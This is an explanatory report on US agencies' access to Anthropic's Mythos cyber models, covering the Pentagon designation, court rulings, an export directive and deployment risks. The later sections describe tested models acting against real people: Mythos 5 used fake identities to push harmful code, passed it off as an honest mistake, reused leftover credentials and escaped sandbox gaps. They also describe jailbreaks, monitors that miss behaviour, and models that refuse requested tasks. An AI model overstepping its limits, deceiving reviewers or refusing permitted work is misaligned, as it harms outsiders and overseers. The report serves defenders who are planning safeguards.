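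Agencies may also get findings from a central team. CISA was reportedly using Mythos to scan government code for bugs by July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). A central team could run the model for agencies that have no specialists, and could notice when several agencies share the same flawed library. Each agency's engineers would still have to confirm what the flaw affects, approve the patch and install it. Before a scan starts, the agency and the central team should agree how many findings the engineers can take each week and who will deal with the urgent ones.

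## Which parts of the US government have been able to use Mythos?

As of early December 2026, civilian federal agencies, states and cities can apply for Mythos 5.2, but the Defense Department's order against using Claude is still in force. CISA has had a Mythos model since June. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect military networks, reportedly began using one in April, and parts of the agency lost access in June.

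Two government actions caused most of the interruptions. In March, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In June, the Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic suspend its two newest models. Commerce withdrew its restrictions after 18 days, but courts have left part of the Defense Department's action in place.

### The dispute over military uses

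US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Defense Department looser terms than it gave commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

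In autumn 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

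Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. The Treasury and the State Department also cut ties with Anthropic, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools.

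### What the designation forbids

A supply chain risk designation is a formal decision that a supplier's products could let someone sabotage or disrupt government systems. A typical concern is a foreign manufacturer that hides a way into the network equipment it sells. Once a supplier is designated, officials can exclude it from certain contracts without the usual process for banning a contractor.

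Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which is why it has both won and lost.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
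| Court | US District Court, Northern California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges refuse to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge rules the designation unlawful | 25 September: judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| Effect in December 2026 | None known | In force |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one that commands troops or forms part of a weapon. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult other officials, decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The section gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases. It also doesn't let the secretary order defence contractors to stop all business with a supplier, so Hegseth's announcement went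 much further than the law did.

The Section 4713 designation covers the Defense Department's information systems, including contractors' use of Claude in them. In the first week of March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended in early September.

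The March ruling in California also blocked Trump's order to the civilian agencies. On 3 April, GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products, Wiley Connect reports. Five days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war. *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit* (Reddy, Talati and Andrews, 2026) notes the tension between the two rulings.

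Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, between those two events. By then, civilian agencies were free to use Anthropic's products again, while the Defense Department was still under orders to remove them.

### The first government users

AWS said that it and Anthropic were giving priority in the April preview to open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet. But Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before the launch, and it later gave government partners access.

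On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration on Mythos. Around the same time, according to press reports that the California court cited, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

The NSA's use is surprising because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had ordered Anthropic's products removed about six weeks before the NSA was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model. Anthropic's supporters can reasonably ask how serious the supposed danger was. Officials might answer that a model can be useful enough to justify some risk in a controlled setting, but the government gave the California court no evidence explaining the apparent contradiction.

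CISA had to wait longer for full access. It got full access around 10 June but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The delay is striking because CISA helps defend the civilian agencies that GovCloud serves.

CISA had access to Mythos Preview, the April model, rather than Mythos 5. This distinction mattered within days because the Commerce Department's restrictions named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. DiMolfetta described CISA's access as current on 17 June, five days after the restrictions began, so it seems to have continued despite them.

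### A voluntary framework for early access

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require companies to get a government license before releasing a model.

Under the framework, officials with early access could examine a model before its release to judge how dangerous it was. That wouldn't entitle the benefits office, or even CISA, to use the model on its own systems afterwards, which is the access a security team wants.

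It is hard to tell how the framework works in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has in effect created a licensing system anyway. For example, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The best evidence for the argument is what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order.

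### How an export rule switched off a model at home

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

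The government acted after it learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 (get around its safeguards), according to *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (Edwards, 2026). Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, a successful jailbreak could give an ordinary Fable user some of the abilities Anthropic reserved for approved defenders.

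Like ITAR, the Commerce Department's export rules can apply inside the United States when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export.

The directive did not mention US citizens, but Tech Policy Press explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were citizens. An email address and a payment card don't establish someone's nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day because that was the only sure way to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

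GovCloud would not automatically protect an agency from another directive like this, because not every user there has to be a US citizen. If the benefits office used Mythos 5.2 and employed one foreign programmer, it could remove that person's access. But Anthropic or AWS would still need to confirm that every other customer had done the same, and either company might find it safer to suspend the whole service before checking.

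### Was the export directive lawful?

According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the directive may not fit the export rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of controlled technology to a foreign person. A user receives Mythos's answers but not the model itself, which stays on the provider's machines. Yet Commerce's letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers.

Commerce could have argued that some answers contain controlled information, since users do receive the answers. But the letter didn't identify any such information, and the Bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay suggests that Commerce could, in principle, have added the models to its list of controlled items instead.

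These objections concern the legal method more than the danger. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The administration argued that a known jailbreak of such a capable model required quick action, and a slower process might have left the model exposed for weeks. Commerce withdrew the directive before any known court ruling on the dispute.

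### How Mythos 5 came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Edwards reports that Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It is unclear whether the group included any government agencies. Fable 5, the more restricted version of the model, remained unavailable, so for a few days only these organisations could use the model.

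Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Anthropic restored both models on its own platforms on 1 July but was still restoring them on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so customers of those services may have waited longer. Only approved users regained access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added safety classifiers to block the reported jailbreak techniques.

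Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word to use when there was no licensing requirement. Anthropic had released Fable 5 without needing approval, but in practice it couldn't bring the model back until Commerce agreed.

In June, Nextgov, a news site that covers federal technology, ran the headline "Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute", which it later displayed alongside Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The headline ties the loss to the supply chain designation, so lifting the export controls would not necessarily have restored the NSA's access.

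It is also unclear when the affected parts of the NSA lost access, because Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off for all customers on 12 June. They may have lost it before then, or they may have had a separate copy on government systems, since Anthropic told the California court that it cannot shut down models deployed there. The word "parts" suggests that other NSA teams kept their access, at least for a time. It is not publicly known which teams kept it or whether the others have regained it.

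### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its views on AI. She found that the Section 3252 designation broke the statute and that officials had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

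Much of the case concerned how Anthropic might interfere with the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no such access to models on the department's systems, and the government didn't rebut it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The department's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

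Lin thought the government's behaviour undermined that claim. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That would be a strange message to send to a company the government seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit approached the risk differently on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also rejected the free speech claim. They found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

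This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to reach a deployed model. A model's training can make it refuse a request even if nobody at the company knows about the request. Katsas worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. Cyber defenders can understand the concern, because Anthropic warns even approved CVP users to expect some refusals. However, unreliability is normally a reason to buy something else, and Lin had already said that the department was free to do that. It is harder to say whether unreliability also justifies using a law written for supply chain threats.

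Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, thinks the department needs more protection than Lin allowed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that courts should review national security decisions but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

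Other outside lawyers side with Anthropic on how to read the 2018 law. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so its members have a direct interest in a narrower rule.

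On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or the full court. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, though the majority had found that the company received both.

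In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court had made no known decision on the petition by early December. Even if it agrees to rehear the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges pause or overturn it.

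The California case may continue too, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal. If it appealed and won, Trump's order to civilian agencies could take effect again. That seems unlikely soon, because CISA, part of the same administration, has been using Mythos on government code.

### Who can apply for the GovCloud offer now?

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Every applicant also has to meet Anthropic's verification and data storage conditions.

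| Organisation | Can it apply to use Mythos 5.2? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agency | Yes | Internal rules and White House guidance |
| State or city | Yes | Systems it shares with the military |
| Contractor, for its own or civilian work | Yes | Code it also uses for the Pentagon |
| Contractor, for Pentagon work | Not while the designation applies | How far the restriction extends |
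| Defense Department, including the NSA | Not while the designation applies | Any exceptions |
| Intelligence agency outside the Defense Department | No known legal bar | Its own rules and what it already uses |

Lin blocked the ban, but civilian agencies still don't have to buy Claude. She left them free to end their contracts for lawful reasons, and some may still be cautious. For example, a security chief at the Treasury might want written approval from the department's leaders before reversing a decision that the Treasury secretary announced publicly. It is unclear whether the White House has since issued the guidance that CISA lacked in June.

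The situation is simpler for states and cities, because Trump's order applied only to federal agencies and the surviving designation concerns the Defense Department's systems. The state benefits office can therefore apply without waiting for the courts. A state's National Guard should be more careful, because some of its computers may belong to or connect to a Defense Department network.

In the spring, government lawyers said that defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and work for other federal agencies, Wiley Connect reports. The lawyers said a contractor could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system. But those statements concerned the Section 3252 designation and may not apply to the one still in force.

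News reports describe the surviving restriction differently. Stanciuc writes that it bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, which could suggest a complete ban. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes it as applying to contractors only in their Pentagon work. The narrower description is more likely to be right, since Lin blocked Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Booz Allen's public support for the GovCloud offer also suggests that at least one large defence contractor believes it can use Claude for non-Pentagon work.

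The boundary is less clear when civilian and military projects share code. Suppose a company uses the same login library in a state benefits website and an Army supply system. It could scan the library with Mythos and argue that the work is for the state. But if it then installs Mythos's patch in the Army system, a Pentagon official might say it has used Claude on a defence contract. The company should ask its Pentagon contracting officer before the scan, because it can't easily remove Mythos's contribution afterwards.

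Bedrock's Impact Level approvals make no difference for the Defense Department itself, because the department can still forbid one company's models on Bedrock. It is not publicly known whether the department finished removing Claude by the September deadline, or whether it has made exceptions for teams that need Mythos.

The designation covers the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency because they belong to the Defense Department. The CIA is outside the department, and no known order now prevents it from using Mythos. But the GovCloud offer could help the CIA only with unclassified systems, such as a public website. Any Mythos model on classified networks would come through a separate arrangement, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published a list of who has one.

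## What could go wrong when an agency runs Mythos on its own systems?

An approved agency lets an AI agent read its code and run commands on its machines. The agent might do something nobody authorised, or draft a patch that breaks a public service. An outsider might steal the agency's login or its list of unpatched flaws. The agency might lose access to the model halfway through the work. Researchers have studied unauthorised actions most closely, partly because a Mythos model has already taken some.

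### Acting outside the permitted scope

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In each run, the agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the real internet in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

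In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed harmful code for a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine in 43 runs is about one in five, but an agency shouldn't expect one job in five to go wrong, because most of the actions AISI counted came from a single long run, and the task was an attack that AISI had made difficult, partly by accident. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly barred the agent from a network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions. AISI also saw unauthorised actions in runs with correct instructions,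 so the mistake doesn't explain all of them.

An agency could easily make a similar mistake. The benefits office might ask the agent to prove that an outsider can reach the records store, but forget to include the job-search diary in the test, even though it is the only way in. The agent might then keep looking for another route, when a human tester would probably phone someone to ask.

### Does Anthropic's reply cover approved users?

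Anthropic replied in detail on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that come with generally released models such as Fable 5. 凤凰网 reports that, according to Anthropic, the system would have blocked and flagged the behaviour at once with those safeguards on. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company made a similar claim in July about separate incidents in its own tests.

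This is a reasonable answer for someone with an ordinary Fable account, and AISI agrees that its test didn't reflect how the public gets these models. It is weaker for CVP users, because Anthropic reduces those safeguards for them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says Mythos 5 ships without any of Fable 5's safety classifiers, whereas Anthropic says it lifted them in some areas.

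What could go wrong probably depends on the access tier. Defense Access doesn't cover building attack tools, so its filters might have stopped some of what Mythos 5 did in the AISI incident. Red Team Access does cover building them, so its filters have to let much more through. No known test shows how much of the incident either set of filters would have blocked.

Filters also can't determine who owns a system, so they may not be able to detect whether the agent is about to contact the benefits office's test site or a neighbouring state's website.

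Checking records afterwards can miss problems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's follow-up study, cites Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. That monitor is separate from the real-time filters, so the finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's reply. It suggests that reviewers should look at what the agent did before they read its explanation.

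Internet access is the part of Anthropic's reply that an agency can control itself, but the agency has to check that the connection is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In one case, Axios reports, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, which Claude compromised.

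Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in records that this search had missed, then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Such behaviour therefore seems much rarer across Anthropic's tests than in AISI's 43 runs, although Claude may have had no internet access in most of the 481 million records.

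### Why written instructions aren't enough

An agency might expect clear instructions about which systems the agent may touch to prevent all this. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a similar approach. They simulated AISI's most serious run, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, and edited the summary of the model's earlier work. Agents on long tasks rely on such summaries because the full record grows too long for the model to process.

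The researchers added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they asked it directly about the same situation and included about four or more of the statements, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. They then added a section with instructions not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

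Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments always favoured continuing. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers keep such a file.

So an engineer can't rely on quizzing the model about the rules before a job, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then act against it. The experiment was harsher than normal use in one respect, because the researchers put the warning in the summary. An agency would normally put its limits in the agent's standing instructions, which might work better.

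A realistic test site could encourage the same error. The benefits office fills its test copy with invented claimants, so an agent might reasonably conclude that the site is fake. If the copy were still connected to the live payments service, the agent could wrongly treat that service as part of the exercise.

### Is Mythos 5.2 safer?

Newer Claude models behave much better in published tests. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge. They switched off the cyber filters for every model.

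| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
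| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the study, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too hard, so it might go ahead with an easier one. Opus 5.5's result is encouraging for agencies that use it in GovCloud. The study didn't test Mythos 5.2 or Sonnet 5.5.

The main evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's own tests in November, which Pogorelec reports. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 and other models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and deliberately left gaps in the isolation. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

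Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but its difference from Opus 5.5 is too small to guide a choice between the two. If an agency left similar gaps in its own setup, and each job independently carried a 3.1% risk, an office that ran 20 jobs would have about a 47% chance of at least one such action. Anthropic built the gaps on purpose, so a well-sealed test copy should carry less risk.

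Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary work. As an invented example, if Mythos 5.2 had recognised half of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its failure rate in the other half would be 6.2%. If it had recognised nine-tenths of them, the rate in the rest would be 31%. It is unknown whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but if it did, the failure rate in ordinary work could be much higher than the average across the scenarios.

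Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty with earlier models. While working on their challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned that its behaviour might be being tested in only 2% of samples, and later Anthropic models did this much more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed, and both explanations could be partly right.

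Suspicion can also make test results look worse than real use, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real ones.

The problem of models suspecting they are being tested predates Mythos 5.2. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of records from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that operators should rely less on tests before release and more on live monitoring, a gradual rollout and repeated decisions about whether to continue. That seems right for an agency, because its own logs will eventually be better evidence of how the model behaves on its systems than Anthropic's test results.

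### A patch that breaks a live service

A patch can do damage even if the agent doesn't misbehave. Suppose Mythos adds a missing access check to the code behind the claimants' payments page, and every test passes. A program that sends payments every Thursday night runs the same code without a logged-in claimant, so the new check blocks it. The office finds out on Friday morning, when claimants haven't been paid.

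商傳媒 describes human approval as a way to avoid this kind of unexpected outage. Approval only helps if the approver knows about the Thursday program, so the person who runs the agent may be the wrong choice. The office should also keep the old version ready to reinstall and avoid releasing changes just before a payment run. If a patch changes the stored records as well as the code, reinstalling the old version won't restore them, and the office will need a backup.

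Reviewers should judge the code separately from the agent's account of it. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer challenged Mythos 5's code during the AISI incident, the model called the problem an honest mistake and appeared to correct it while trying to add the harmful code again. Although the model was attacking a stranger's project, which is very different from repairing its operator's website, a convincing explanation is still poor evidence that a patch is safe.

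An agency can enforce human approval itself, whether or not the GovCloud offer does. If the agent's login can propose changes but can't accept or install them, none of its changes reach the live site until an employee approves them. An engineer with 15 patches to approve before the weekend may rush, so the office should also limit how many patches it handles in a week.

### Stolen access to an approved account

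An attacker who took over the benefits office's account would face only the reduced blocks that apply to it, and one who took over the computer that runs the agent would probably get the office's source code too. Anthropic's sign-in rules make a stolen password less useful, but they don't help much once an attacker controls a computer where an engineer has already signed in.

The office can reduce that danger by running the agent on a separate machine that nobody uses for email or browsing. It should also delete test accounts and temporary passwords after each job. In the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used, and a human thief could do the same. Deleting them also protects the office from its own agent, which might otherwise use leftover credentials without permission. Anthropic's sandbox test measured whether a model would do this.

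Unusual account activity may be the first sign of a theft. The agency could alert someone outside the security team when the account is busy at night, spends far more than usual or sends requests that name another organisation's systems. An agency with zero data retention needs to keep its own records to detect this activity.

### A list of unrepaired flaws

A list of unrepaired flaws from a Mythos review would be valuable to an attacker. GovCloud protects the copy that passes through Bedrock, but staff soon copy the findings into emails, meeting notes and the system where engineers track repairs. Hundreds of employees and contractors may have access to that system.

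AISI and Anthropic faced a similar problem when they investigated the July incident together. They let a few researchers at each organisation read the full records and gave a larger group versions without the sensitive details. The benefits office could do much the same. The engineer who repairs the payments page needs full details of that flaw but no information about the records store, while managers need only the number of serious flaws and the dates for fixing them.

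Good logging makes this problem worse, since a complete record of the agent's work also contains every flaw it found. The office could keep a log of commands and connections for a long time and store the instructions for reproducing flaws separately, where fewer people can read them. Those instructions can stay sensitive after the repair, because they would still work in another state that runs the same commercial software and hasn't installed the fix.

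### Losing the model

An agency could lose Mythos for reasons that have nothing to do with its own conduct, as Mythos 5's users did in June.

Losing a model used only for reviews wouldn't take the claimants' website offline. The loss would be more serious if the office required a Mythos scan before every release, because it then couldn't install even an urgent repair without changing its rules. A scan should have a manual alternative that someone has tried at least once.

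The office should also keep its test scripts and findings in ordinary files that engineers can use without the model. Opus 5.5 is the obvious substitute, since the June order didn't affect Anthropic's Opus models, but it wouldn't help if the agency lost access to all of Anthropic's models, as many federal agencies did in February. OpenAI's models are also available in GovCloud, so the agency could test one of them on old flaws before it needs a replacement.

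### What a careful agency would require

AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. That is a good standard for an agency too, and most of the work of meeting it comes before the agent starts.

AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access for each cyber test instead of granting it by default. The benefits office's agent has to reach Bedrock, because the model runs there, but it needs no other outside connection if engineers download the necessary software first. Before each job, an engineer should confirm that the test machine can't reach a public website or the live payments database. This check takes a few minutes and would probably have revealed the faulty setup behind Anthropic's four incidents.

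AISI also advises testers to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task and to limit in advance what it could do. For the office, that means letting the agent read only the repositories it needs and change only the test copy. To search for exploit chains, the office can copy all the connected services into the isolated environment. This takes more work than connecting the agent to the live services but is much safer.

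The task also needs checking. After its faulty instructions in July, AISI is adding checks that each challenge has a permitted solution. An engineer at the office can't always know whether a suspected flaw is real, so the instructions should let the agent finish by reporting that it couldn't confirm the flaw. A time limit would also help, since AISI's agent kept searching for new routes when the intended one failed.

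Logging works best when somebody sees the warning in time. The unauthorised actions in AISI's test began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. A small agency may not be able to build that, but it can send an immediate alert whenever the test machine tries to contact an unapproved address. The log should come from the network and the machine, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

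The office could sensibly follow the Institute for Security and Technology's advice on gradual rollout. For the first month, Mythos could be limited to reading code. If the logs look normal, it could then run tests on the isolated copy, and the security chief could decide each quarter whether to continue. Each new version of the model should start again with only reading code, because Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved so differently in AISI's simulated challenges that a good record with one version is weak evidence about the next.

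## Should the strongest cyber models go only to verified defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their strongest cyber models for users they have checked. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The same capability helps attackers and defenders.
2. A company can tell the two apart well enough by checking who applicants are and what they do.
3. Restriction gives defenders a head start, because attackers have to wait for a similar model.
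4. Defenders can use the head start to repair their systems.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If a developer could remove a model's attacking skills, it could sell the rest of the model to anyone. An agency gains little from a head start if it can't install its patches before the head start ends.

### Does the same capability help both sides?

Some requests are equally useful to an attacker and a defender. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a Mac program that gets past the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome cookies, which can keep someone signed in to a website. An authorised tester might want this program to show what a thief could take from a clerk's laptop.

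OpenAI's general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused that request. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, supplied the program. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of similar requests in an internal test, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Defensive and offensive security work are easier to tell apart by their results than by the skills they require. Anthropic argued in August that the risk is highest when a user can instruct the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. It therefore lets Claude Security customers scan their own code with Mythos without giving them direct access to the model. On this view, a company could restrict access to the model but share its defensive results widely.

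But a product does only what its maker planned. The benefits office might want to know whether its booking service, job-search diary and records store together expose private files. If the maker hadn't built that check, someone would have to instruct the model directly. Shared results can therefore reduce the need for restricted access but probably can't replace that access.

### Moonshot's attempt to leave out attack skills

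Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to weaken the attacking skills themselves. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Moonshot can't check who uses the downloaded copies or recall them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

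Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so most of the improvement came from something other than the removed material, most likely general coding ability. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test.

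This supports the premise that attack skills are hard to separate from useful ones. It also suggests that a developer can weaken the attack skills without ruining the model, although no coding score is known for the version without the cuts. The benefit may not last, because someone could train the downloaded model on attack material again or use DeepSeek's model instead.

Moonshot's approach does have one advantage over verification. A defender who wants to use K3.1 Pro doesn't have to ask anyone's permission.

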